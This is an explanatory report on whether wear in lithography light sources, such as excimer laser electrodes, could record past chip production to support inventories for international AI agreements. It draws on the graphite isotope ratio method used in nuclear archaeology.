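# Wear in Lithography Light Sources as a Record of Past Chip Production

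## How chips are exposed and why past exposures might need counting

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to transfer a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The light comes in pulses, billions of them over the life of a machine, and each pulse slightly damages the light source and the optics. Because this damage accumulates, an inspector could in principle examine a worn machine and estimate how much it had printed, even if the factory's records were missing or false. Such estimates could help with proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that would restrict AI chips, because nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips that already exist.

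### How a scanner prints a wafer

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in a modern chip factory, or fab. Chipmakers build circuits on it in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above. For each patterned layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist, then loads the wafer into a scanner, the lithography machine that projects the pattern. The pattern is on a mask, a plate that usually carries the design at four times its final size, and the scanner's optics shrink the image onto the resist.

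A scanner cannot expose a whole wafer at once. It works through rectangular fields of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, about a hundred to a wafer. Within a field the light forms a narrow slit. Mask and wafer sweep past the slit in step, so that the image builds up across the field, and then the wafer shifts and the sweep begins again. (The field also caps the size of a die, the single piece of silicon that the fab later cuts from the wafer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the largest possible logic die at about 850 square millimetres, which is almost exactly one field.)

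Every point in the field lies under the slit for many pulses, whose combined energy per unit area is the resist dose. If each of *N* equal pulses delivers an energy density *e* at the wafer, the dose is *D* = *N* × *e*. For example, a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre might come from 60 pulses of 0.5 millijoules per square centimetre each. A less sensitive resist needs more pulses, or stronger ones, for the same wafer. Converting a pulse count into a wafer count therefore requires knowing the doses.

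After exposure, a developer fluid dissolves either the exposed or the unexposed resist, depending on the type of resist. The fab etches or implants the wafer through the openings, strips off the remaining resist, and starts on the next layer. A wafer pass is one wafer exposed once on one scanner. An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers, and the densest can take two or more passes each. A finished wafer has therefore gone through dozens of passes, usually on several scanners, and no one machine has a record of them all.

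### Two kinds of light

The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern a single exposure can print. The standard rule gives the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next in a dense grating) as *k* × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength. NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best scanners that use 193-nanometre light have an NA of 1.35, so their smallest possible half-pitch is about 36 nanometres. With 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nanometres. In practice, fabs print half-pitches somewhat larger than these limits.

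Excimer lasers supply the longer wavelengths. An excimer laser sends a high-voltage discharge between two electrodes in a chamber of gas. If the gas contains argon and fluorine, the discharge forms short-lived molecules of argon fluoride (ArF), which emit light at 193 nanometres as they break up. Krypton fluoride (KrF) emits at 248 nanometres. Each discharge makes one pulse of light, and the laser fires several thousand times a second.

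Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is made from molten tin. A droplet generator shoots tens of thousands of tin droplets a second into a vacuum vessel, where an infrared laser hits each one and turns it into a plasma hot enough to radiate at 13.5 nanometres. A large collector mirror gathers that light and sends it to the scanner. Air and glass both absorb light at this wavelength, so the whole path is in vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

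Fabs use KrF light for coarse layers, ArF light for finer ones, and EUV light for the densest layers of leading-edge chips. According to the notes to a draft treaty that accompanies the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, most AI chips are made with versions of a five-nanometre process from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. That process uses EUV, but excimer light (KrF and ArF) still patterns most of the layers.

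A fab can also make AI chips without EUV. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR on a seven-nanometre-class process with no EUV machines. Without EUV, a fab splits a dense layer's pattern across several ArF exposures or adds etching and deposition steps. Export controls keep EUV scanners out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-built equivalents until after 2030. An inspector who looked only at EUV sources would therefore learn nothing about China's own production of AI chips, which makes the excimer lasers used for ArF exposures at least as important.

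### The chips made before inspectors arrive

Several groups have drafted agreements under which states would limit the development of powerful AI. Most focus on chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors that only a few firms can make. Such an agreement has to start with an inventory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give each party 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and to submit a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations and, where available, serial numbers.

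The proposals for tracking chips not yet made are detailed and look workable. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitors follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site, and any facility they cannot track must stop making AI chips. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, requiring the consensus of the treaty's executive council even for equipment sales between parties. The reason, according to the notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is that a chip is useful for a few years while a fab can keep producing for many, and a country might join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

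Other texts propose similar measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that makers register every high-performance chip at manufacture in a central, tamper-proof registry, and that surprise inspections check for diverted chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking chips and halting any fab that escapes the tracking. It adds that tracking manufacturing equipment as well would strengthen the controls as an agreement extends to smaller quantities of computing power.

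*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the fullest account of what inspectors would do inside a fab. They would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a plant has the capacity its owner claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and they think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert production for years.

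All of these measures monitor production from the day inspectors arrive. The same texts offer much less on earlier production. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. The draft by Scher and colleagues lists many ways to find existing chips, including mandatory reporting, satellite images, electricity use, interviews and whistleblowers. But most of these methods locate data centres. Inspectors could use them to find a hidden site, but not to work out how many chips should exist, so they wouldn't know when the search was finished.

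Sales records can help establish how many chips were made, and the draft relies on them for that purpose. It would have manufacturers and distributors open their books for the previous few years, with international inspectors checking samples. These records are less reliable when they belong to firms inside the state whose honesty is in question. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. Smuggling makes the total less certain still, and they estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats showing that no actor has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking what the known chips do. A state could pass every check on its declared data centres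 without showing that it has no others.

### How accurate the count must be

How much a miscount matters depends on how the agreement uses the count. One simple deal would have each side destroy an agreed fraction of its chips, without monitoring how chips are used. In an online debate about this idea, its proponent expected intelligence agencies to estimate the other side's chips to within about 5 percent, in part because nobody is likely to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary records will exist. A respondent was much less confident, noting that two public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by 50 percent and doubting that intelligence agencies would beat independent researchers within the next few years. China might also rationally distrust production documents written by American chipmakers, and the United States might distrust those written by Chinese chipmakers.

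The reply added a calculation, worked out in full here. Suppose the count misses a share *m* of the true stock, and the state destroys a share *d* of the counted chips. The fraction left is (1 − *d*)(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 1 − *d* + *dm*, instead of the 1 − *d* that the agreement was meant to leave. The table applies this formula to two sizes of error. In the second, the true stock is 50 percent larger than the estimate, so the count missed a third of the chips.

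| Share destroyed | Intended remainder | Remainder if the count misses 5% | Remainder if the count misses a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 34% |

Deeper cuts require a more accurate starting count. With a cut of half, a 5 percent error in that count hardly matters. With a cut of 90 percent, the same error leaves the cheating side with about 1.5 times as many chips as the deal allows, and with a cut of 99 percent, about six times as many.

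Public estimates fall well short of 5 percent accuracy. Huawei's 2025 output is a fair test because the year is over and several groups have tried to count it. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress during 2025 that Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that an analyst at Mizuho Securities forecast shipments of 700,000. Yet in December the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, "double the highest public estimates", although Mizuho's forecast had been public since May.

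Some of this spread comes from people counting different things. Kessler's figure was for capacity, while the others were for output or shipments. Huawei could also ship chips that no Chinese fab had exposed. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC-made logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025. Each 910C also contains two of these dies, so counting dies gives twice the number that counting chips does.

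Other reports cover only one model. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Huawei plans to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, not counting Huawei's other Ascend chips.

More recent figures are closer together. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 Ascend units for 2025, and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* gives a figure of about 812,000 from the market researcher IDC. This agreement is some evidence that estimates can be accurate to within 5 percent, but perhaps not much, because estimators in this field read one another's work and the two totals may not be independent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, for example, draws on company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports.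 Most of the database's own 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two.

The uncertainty is wider still for a country's whole stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and calls the answer "unknowable for any tight ranges". It raised its estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after news of one smuggling case involving executives of the server maker Supermicro. Intelligence agencies may know more than any of these authors, but they might not be able to persuade the other side of what they know.

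### A record inside the machine

A physical record of production would not depend on anyone's paperwork. Nuclear inspectors can estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium output from one such record, the traces in its graphite. The question for chips is whether inspectors could similarly estimate how much a fab has exposed over its life from the wear in its light sources and optics, and how precisely.

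No published proposal appears to develop this idea for lithography. The closest provisions are in the agreement texts, which call for tracking EUV machines and checking a fab's claimed capacity. Both concern what a fab has and could make, and neither involves estimating past production from the condition of the equipment.

Even a perfect record would establish only part of the inventory. A light source wears the same way whether it exposes AI chips or phone processors, and a record in Chinese fabs covers only what those fabs exposed. In ChinaTalk's breakdown, chips from Chinese designers make up about 900,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and some of those contain the dies from TSMC. The rest are foreign chips that China bought, smuggled in or uses through the cloud. Any trace of their manufacture is in machines elsewhere, mostly in Taiwan.

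To set the baseline for a 90 percent cut without other evidence, a wear record would have to show past production to within a few percent. Detecting a false declaration takes less precision. If a fab declared half of its true output, an estimate accurate to within 30 percent would put the real total between 1.4 and 2.6 times the declared one, which would be enough to ask the fab for an explanation.

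## Reactor graphite, the model for a physical production record

Nuclear archaeology reconstructs a country's past output of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from physical evidence at the sites where they were made. Its best-tested technique, the graphite isotope ratio method, uses small samples of graphite from a reactor's core to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has produced over its life. Whether a worn laser or mirror could provide a similar record of chip production depends on which properties of graphite the method relies on.

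The field grew out of the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the Federation of American Scientists called for research into physical evidence for checking production records. The US Department of Energy then funded a programme at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes the programme's work.

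Fetter (1993) explained in *Nuclear Archaeology* that records alone would not be enough, because people who knew a plant well could invent an operating history with no internal contradictions. For example, a state that had secretly made plutonium could write a history in which its reactor was never refuelled, and hide the spent fuel. Inspecting the reactor's design would not expose the lie, because the same reactor could have run in many different ways. At the time, Western analysts were suspicious of North Korea's claim that it had run its reactor only at low power and never refuelled it.

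### Neutrons, plutonium and graphite

A production reactor makes plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons. Each uranium-235 nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons. On average, one splits another nucleus, which keeps the reaction going, and about one more enters a uranium-238 nucleus, which then decays into plutonium-239. The reactor makes about a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat. In many reactors the fuel sits in channels through a large stack of graphite, which slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes cores with up to 2,000 channels, each about six metres long.

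Operators replace the fuel often, but the graphite stays for the life of the reactor, with neutrons passing through it the whole time. The neutron fluence at a point is the total number of neutrons that have crossed a unit area there. The fissions that release these neutrons also drive plutonium production, so the fluence in the graphite rises in step with the plutonium made in the fuel beside it.

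The laboratory considered other parts of the reactor before settling on graphite. Operators routinely replaced control rods and coolant pipes, so these could reveal only what the reactor had made since the last replacement. The shielding stayed in place, but *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* (Reid, Morgan and colleagues, 1999) explains that the neutron flux there varied too much from one spot to the next.

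### Why the method uses a ratio

The useful signal comes from impurities such as boron, titanium and uranium, which even highly purified graphite contains at parts per million or less. When an impurity atom captures a neutron, it becomes a different isotope (a heavier or lighter version of the same element) or a different element. Carbon alone would make a poor record, partly because nitrogen in the core also turns into carbon when it absorbs neutrons.

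The ratio of an impurity's isotopes is more useful than the amount that remains, because nobody knows how much there was to begin with. Among the graphites that Reid and colleagues list from Hanford, the US production site in Washington State, one grade has 8.2 parts per million of titanium and another has 0.001. Concentrations vary even within a single block. But an element's isotopes occur in nearly the same proportions everywhere in nature, and purification does not change those proportions except in very light elements such as lithium. Natural boron has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as the fluence rises, along the same curve however much boron the graphite started with.

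The curve is an exponential:

*R* = *R*₀ × e^(−σΦ), and therefore Φ = ln(*R*₀ / *R*) / σ

Here *R*₀ is the natural ratio, *R* is the measured ratio, Φ is the neutron fluence, and σ is the cross-section of boron-10, an area that expresses how readily its nuclei absorb neutrons. Gesh works through an example from BEPO, an early British experimental reactor. The natural ratio is 0.248, and a sample from the most heavily exposed part of the core measured 0.0261. A cross-section of 2,830 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres then gives a fluence of about 0.8 × 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre. For such a simple calculation, this agrees well with the published peak value of 1 × 10²¹ for that core.

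The same formula shows why boron cannot be used for every reactor. An error of 1 percent in the measured ratio causes an error of 1/(σΦ) percent in the fluence. For the BEPO sample, σΦ is about 2.25, so the fluence error is less than half a percent. In a reactor with a hundredth of that exposure, the ratio would hardly have changed, and the same 1 percent error would cause a 44 percent error in the fluence. With ten times BEPO's exposure, one atom of boron-10 would remain for every 24 billion of boron-11, far too few to measure. Reid and colleagues note that high-power reactors like those at Hanford use up their measurable boron-10 within a few years.

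Inspectors therefore need a rough idea of a reactor's power and working life before they choose an element. The table combines Gesh's list of indicators with the reactions behind them.

| Element | Ratio measured | What neutrons do | Suitable fluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | boron-10 / boron-11 | Destroy boron-10 | Low |
| Lithium | lithium-6 / lithium-7 | Destroy lithium-6 | Low to intermediate |
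| Titanium | titanium-48 / titanium-49 | Turn titanium-48 into titanium-49 | Intermediate to high |
| Uranium | uranium-235 / uranium-238 and uranium-236 / uranium-238 | Split uranium-235 or turn it into uranium-236 | Low to high |
| Plutonium, formed from the uranium impurity | plutonium-240, -241 and -242, each against plutonium-239 | Build up successively heavier isotopes | Low to high |

Titanium's isotope ratio changes much more slowly than boron's. *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method* (Jung and Göttsche, 2022) models a heavy-water reactor. At more than a hundred times BEPO's fluence, the modeled titanium ratio has fallen from a natural value near 14 to 1.7, which is still easy to measure.

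Uranium is useful over a wide range because it offers many ratios. To find out whether graphite contains enough of it, Reid and colleagues irradiated ten small samples in a research reactor at the University of Missouri. A few parts per billion were enough. Six ratios could each serve as an indicator, and the measurements mostly agreed with a simple model of the reactor. But two of the ten samples gave inconsistent results, apparently because of contamination. The graphite had been stored near buildings where uranium was handled, and machining off the surface had not cleaned it.

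### From samples to a reactor's total

Inspectors can collect samples with a machine that reactor operators already use to check the condition of their graphite. The machine goes into a fuel channel and cuts out a plug about a centimetre across and two centimetres long, and the inspectors record where the plug came from. Operators sampled the Hanford reactors and Britain's gas-cooled reactors several hundred times during their working lives without harm, so inspectors need not wait until a reactor has closed permanently.

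The laboratory next cleans the sample, because leaking fuel can leave uranium and plutonium on the channel wall, and boron and lithium are common in the environment. It then measures the isotopes with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass and counts them. For titanium and uranium, chemists usually burn the graphite to ash, dissolve it and separate out the element. As little as 100 nanograms is enough, and the results are precise to between a few tenths of a percent and 1 percent. For boron, the laboratory can use an ion beam to measure the isotope ratio on the sample's surface without destroying the sample.

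Each ratio gives a local estimate of plutonium production. Analysts model one fuel channel and the graphite around it, and calculate how the ratio should change as plutonium accumulates in each centimetre of fuel. For the BEPO sample, the boron and uranium ratios both gave an estimate of about 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre.

The analysts estimate the total by fitting a smooth three-dimensional surface to these local values, giving the most precise samples the most weight. A few samples are enough because neutrons travel far between collisions in graphite, so the fluence falls gradually from a peak at the centre of the core to roughly a quarter of that at the edge. The fit also averages out random errors. In a demonstration by Gesh, simulated readings with errors of up to 10 percent produced a curve within 1 percent of the true one.

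### The test at Trawsfynydd

Between 1995 and 1997 the laboratory tried the whole procedure on Unit II at Trawsfynydd, a gas-cooled nuclear power station in Wales that was about to be decommissioned. The operator, Nuclear Electric, provided the reactor and fuel designs and the operating history but withheld its plutonium figures. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, the analysts made their estimate without knowing what the operator had declared. Collecting the 90 samples cost £90,500.

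Working mostly from titanium ratios, the analysts estimated plutonium production at 3.63 tonnes, with a calculated standard error of 5.2 percent, or about 190 kilograms. Wood and colleagues report that the estimate was within 0.3 percent of the operator's figure, a difference of about 11 kilograms.

The method is unlikely to do this well every time. If the standard error was 5.2 percent, an estimate would land within 0.3 percent of the truth only about one time in twenty. Either the analysts were lucky or their error calculation was too cautious, and one trial is not enough to tell which. The titanium was also so scarce that they needed special statistical techniques to correct a bias in the measurements. They had help from an operator with nothing to hide, who told them how the reactor had run. Still, the test shows that the whole procedure works on a real reactor, with an error of a few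 percent.

### How large the errors are

The laboratory was mainly interested in Russia, which had made all of its weapons plutonium in 13 graphite reactors. Outsiders had only a rough idea of how much it had made. One Russian specialist published estimates of 125 tonnes and 150 tonnes within a few weeks of each other, and Wood and colleagues equate the difference with roughly 3,500 warheads.

An early study of a generic production reactor assumed about 30 samples, one indicator element and very little knowledge of how the reactor had run. It projected a standard error of about 7 percent. A later calculation with more realistic assumptions brought this down to 2.55 percent. Wood and colleagues break down both results:

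| Source of error | Little information | Realistic information |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cross-sections | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Graphite temperature | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Burnup of the fuel | 2.2% | 0.62% |
| Fuel enrichment | 1.6% | 0.42% |
| Coolant temperature | 1.48% | 0.29% |
| Fuel temperature | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Combined | 6.46% | 2.55% |

The combined figures are the square roots of the summed squares. On that basis, about half of the improvement comes from knowing more about how the operators ran the reactor. Inspectors would learn this mainly from records, so the method reduces their dependence on paperwork but does not eliminate it.

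Adding together the estimates for several reactors should also reduce the percentage error, because independent errors partly cancel. Wood and colleagues calculate that for 13 reactors of similar size, each estimated with an independent error of 5 percent, the total has an error of 5/√13, or about 1.4 percent. They concede that the errors would not be fully independent, since the reactors have similar designs and the laboratory would use similar methods, but they think most of the error would come from the separate isotope measurements.

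The paper's own error table suggests that combining reactors reduces the error only slightly. If each estimate has an independent error *s* and all *n* share a common error *c*, the error of the total is √(*s*²/*n* + *c*²). Cross-sections account for 2.4 of the 2.55 percent, and an error in published nuclear data would push every reactor's estimate in the same direction. If *c* is 2.4 percent and *s* is the remaining 0.86 percent, combining 13 reactors only reduces the error from 2.55 to 2.41 percent. The same limit would apply to a fab with many scanners if inspectors used one faulty calibration to read them all.

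Jung and Göttsche doubt that a single best estimate with a standard error is the right way to report the result, because inspectors often know only the range in which some quantity lay. They ran reactor models many times with inputs drawn from such ranges and reported intervals that contain 95 percent of the resulting plutonium estimates. For North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and a Canadian type of heavy-water reactor, the intervals ranged from ±3.4 to ±10 percent. They cite an earlier analysis by Heasler and colleagues that put the error for a generic graphite reactor at 1.6 percent. Jung and Göttsche's figures are probably too low for a real inspection, because they left out several known sources of error and modelled only the estimate for one spot in the core.

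Much of the uncertainty in their models came from burnup, the energy that operators extract from each kilogram of fuel before removing it. Fuel that stays in longer yields less plutonium for the same fluence. In one example, the boron ratio in the Yongbyon graphite has fallen to 0.04. If inspectors know the burnup fairly well, this implies that the reactor made 57 to 62 kilograms of plutonium. If they know it poorly, the range is 51 to 62 kilograms, and the uncertainty grows from roughly one weapon's worth to three. (Jung and Göttsche write that earlier studies had not treated burnup as uncertain, but Wood and colleagues did include it, under the name "goal exposure".)

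Even a perfect production figure would not give the size of today's stockpile. Chemical plants fail to recover 1 to 5 percent of the plutonium in spent fuel, and Wood and colleagues treat the resulting uncertainty of 1 to 2 percent as a practical limit on how accurate the method needs to be. Later losses can be larger and harder to trace. The United States estimated in 1996 that 3.4 tonnes of its plutonium had gone into waste. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (Göttsche, 2024) reports that more recent assessments put the figure at 12.7 tonnes.

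### Later work

Researchers have since extended the approach to heavy-water reactors, which have no graphite but do have a permanent metal vessel around the fuel channels. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, propose sampling impurities in that vessel's aluminium. Rademacher and Göttsche (2024), in *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology*, return to Trawsfynydd, using several isotope ratios together to try to recover details such as the reactor's power level and operating period as well as its total output.

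Other researchers study the waste left over when plants extract plutonium from spent fuel. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had done this only once, and showed inspectors the plutonium. Plutonium-240 made up 2.4 percent of that plutonium, but about 2.25 percent of the plutonium in the waste. The mismatch meant the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, although the inspectors could not work out the full history. Göttsche simulates a harder case, in which waste from a declared production run and a hidden one has mixed in the same tank. Measurements of five isotopes were enough to recover the date and burnup of both runs, and adding the state's declaration about the first run reduced the uncertainty about the hidden one by 30 to 50 percent.

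Operating records can supply some of the information that isotopes don't. In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) reconstructed a day in 2010 at a Norwegian research reactor from a paper chart of coolant temperatures and a digital log from radiation detectors. Both records showed the same six shutdowns, and because the instruments worked independently and measured different things, a forger would have to alter both records consistently.

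States have been slow to use nuclear archaeology. The United States held practice exercises with Canada in 2021 and with Britain in 2022, and participants in the second cut graphite samples from a closed reactor. But Göttsche finds no mention of nuclear archaeology in any state's declaration of its nuclear material, and expects the full set of methods to need at least another decade of work.

### What a good production record requires

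Wood and colleagues say that the method depends on measurable impurities that stay where they are, graphite that remains for the reactor's life, and enough knowledge of reactor physics to connect fluence with plutonium. In terms that could apply to any machine, the requirements come to six:

1. The part stays in place for the machine's whole life.
2. Inspectors know what state it started in.
3. Physics fixes how much it changes per unit of exposure.
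4. The change neither levels off nor reverses.
5. Nothing except exposure causes the change.
6. Inspectors can calculate how much product a given exposure made.

Graphite comes close to meeting all six. One exception is that not all of the graphite in a Russian reactor is permanent. Operators lined the fuel channels with graphite sleeves about a centimetre thick and replaced them as they deformed, so a sleeve has received only a fraction of the reactor's lifetime fluence. An inspector who sampled only a sleeve would badly underestimate production. Wood and colleagues consider this manageable, because their samples are several centimetres long and the permanent block lies just behind the sleeve. If the whole core had consisted of consumable parts, meaning parts that operators replace on a schedule, inspectors would have had to find every discarded piece and add up the fluences, and they would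 have needed the operator's records to know whether any pieces were missing.

The isotope ratio provides a known starting state, but this is easy to lose. The contaminated graphite from Hanford had never been in a reactor, yet its uranium already looked partly irradiated. Water leaks cause the opposite error. Several Russian reactors have leaked cooling water into their graphite. Wood and colleagues warn that this could "reset the meter" by adding impurities with natural isotope ratios, which would make the graphite appear less exposed than it was. Inspectors could avoid the affected areas or try to separate the new impurities from the original ones.

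The method counts transmuted atoms instead of measuring wear because it needs a response fixed by physics. Neutrons also damage graphite by knocking atoms out of position. Fetter considered using that damage as a record, but noted that it tracks fluence less accurately than the atoms that neutrons create. One reason is that displaced atoms can move back into place when the graphite is hot, so the damage depends on temperature as well as exposure. The same problem could arise in lithography, where all the evidence is some form of damage. Damage can still be informative. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) examines PTFE, or Teflon, as a record of past uranium enrichment. Alpha particles from uranium change how much heat the plastic gives off when it recrystallises. The effect was large enough to detect at the doses expected from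 making a single weapon's worth of material, and to distinguish weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel.

Boron fails the fourth condition in a powerful reactor because it runs out. Gasner and Glaser point out that other ratios can reach a maximum or minimum and then reverse. Near that turning point, a large change in fluence barely alters the reading. Inspectors avoid both problems by switching elements, and using several at once also makes cheating harder. Gesh calls the method resistant to tampering because only neutrons can change the ratios, but a state could still add foreign material to the core. It would then have to make the boron, titanium and uranium ratios all match the same false fluence.

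The weakest step in the graphite method is converting neutron fluence into an amount of product. A reactor can use its spare neutrons to make tritium, another weapons material, instead of plutonium, and the core receives the same fluence either way. Later studies suggest that inspectors might be able to tell the two apart to some extent. Fetter concluded that without a way to do this, inspectors can only check whether the declared amounts of plutonium and tritium together fit the fluence.

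## Excimer laser chambers and what each pulse wears away

The discharge chamber is the gas-filled vessel in which an excimer laser makes its light. Every pulse removes a little metal from the two electrodes inside, so their wear gives a rough count of the pulses the chamber has fired. But fabs replace chambers every year or so, so one chamber covers only a small part of a laser's life. Newer designs also wear far more slowly than older ones, so an examiner would need to know the chamber's design to estimate its pulse count.

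Most public data on this wear come from the laser manufacturers Cymer, based in San Diego and now owned by the Dutch scanner maker ASML, and Gigaphoton, based in Japan. Their engineers measured wear to reduce it or schedule repairs, not to reconstruct a laser's past use.

### One pulse, step by step

*Discharge laser having electrodes with sputter cavities and discharge peaks*, a Cymer patent (Morton, Bor and Onkels, 2003), describes a typical KrF chamber from around the year 2000. Its two brass electrodes, each about half a metre long, face each other across a gap of 20 millimetres. The gas is about 1 percent krypton and 0.1 percent fluorine, and the rest is neon.

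A pulse begins when a power supply charges a capacitor to between 500 and 1,200 volts. A switch then releases the charge into a circuit that raises the voltage and squeezes the energy into a shorter and shorter burst. When the voltage across the gap between the electrodes reaches about 15,000 volts, the gas breaks down and current flows for about 30 nanoseconds. Some erosion is part of how the laser works, because metal atoms knocked off the electrodes become ions and help sustain the current.

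The current puts about 2.5 joules into a strip of gas 3 millimetres wide, where krypton fluoride forms and gives off light. The light gains energy as it passes back and forth along the electrodes between a partly reflecting mirror and the line-narrowing module. The module's prisms and grating send back only a very narrow band of wavelengths, because the scanner's lenses cannot bring a wider band to a single focus. The finished pulse carries about 10 millijoules, or 0.4 percent of the energy that went in. A fan blows the used gas out of the gap before the next pulse.

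Lasers for the finest ArF layers have two chambers, one that makes a weak beam with a narrow band of wavelengths and another that amplifies it. Cymer introduced this arrangement in 2003, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2012, the company's annual report to US regulators. Each chamber has its own electrodes, and both chambers discharge for every pulse, so an examiner would have two wear records to compare. *XLA 300*, by Trintchouk, Ishihara and colleagues, describes the first production laser of this kind to fire 6,000 pulses a second, which finished its acceptance tests in October 2005.

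### What the pulses wear away

The cathode, which is negative when the pulse begins, loses metal mostly to sputtering, in which positive ions from the gas hit the surface and knock atoms loose. The anode erodes mainly because of fluorine. Ujazdowski, Cates and Morton (2003), in *Flow shaping electrode with erosion pad for gas discharge laser*, explain that negative fluorine ions remain in the gap after each pulse. In the first few nanoseconds of the next pulse, the voltage drives them into the anode, where they combine with the metal. The anode loses about four times as much metal as the cathode.

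Morton and colleagues estimate that the anode loses about 3 grams per billion pulses, and that this removes one layer of atoms every 2,250 pulses and lowers the surface by about half a millimetre over 10 billion pulses.

These figures are inconsistent. At 3 grams per billion, 10 billion pulses would remove 30 grams of brass, or about 3.5 cubic centimetres. The discharge touches about 1,500 square millimetres of the anode, so the loss would be 2.4 millimetres deep, nearly five times the stated depth. The inventors had little reason to refine the rate, because the patent's argument for a new electrode surface does not depend on its exact value, but an inspector would need a much better calibration.

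The gas stream carries off much of the lost metal, some of it as a dust of copper and zinc fluorides. Fluoride also builds up on the anode as an insulating crust. Near the end of an electrode's life, this crust can cover 50 to 80 percent or more of the discharge surface, and the current then passes through holes in it 50 to 100 micrometres across. The metal under the crust almost stops eroding, while the bare metal erodes faster.

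As the surface changes, the discharge widens, shifts sideways or splits. The beam deteriorates, and the laser needs more voltage to produce the same pulse energy. *Training Data Creation Method, Machine Learning Method, Consumable Management Device* (2023), a Gigaphoton patent application, describes how the controller raises the voltage for as long as it can, then adds gas to raise the pressure. When that no longer works, the laser stops and exchanges all of its gas. Fresh gas restores performance, but the pressure needed after each exchange gradually rises over time. The chamber reaches the end of its life when the pressure reaches its permitted maximum, or when the voltage reaches a limit between 17.5 and 20 kilovolts.

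The laser's optics wear too. Its windows and prisms are usually calcium fluoride, which withstands 193-nanometre light better than most materials but not indefinitely. Rokitski, Rafac and colleagues, all from Cymer, describe two kinds of damage. Tiny particles of calcium metal form inside the crystal, and the surface turns into calcium carbonate. The risk is much higher inside the laser than in the scanner, because the beam there is narrower and its pulses are shorter and more intense. (The weaker beam in the scanner still slowly compacts any silica glass in its path.)

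### What an examiner could read from a removed chamber

The most useful measurement for an examiner comes from another Gigaphoton patent application. Tsushima, Wakabayashi and Matsunaga (2015), in *Laser Apparatus And Method Of Controlling Laser Apparatus*, compared the wear on electrodes with the total electrical energy that had gone into them, and found the two roughly proportional. The energy of one pulse is

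*E* = *k* × *C* × *V*² / 2

where *V* is the charging voltage, *C* is the capacitance of the first capacitor, and *k* allows for losses in the circuit. If *R* is the amount of wear and α is the wear per joule, then *R* is α times the sum of *E* over all pulses. An examiner could turn this around to estimate the number of pulses:

*N* = *R* / (α × *Ē*)

where *Ē* is the average energy per pulse.

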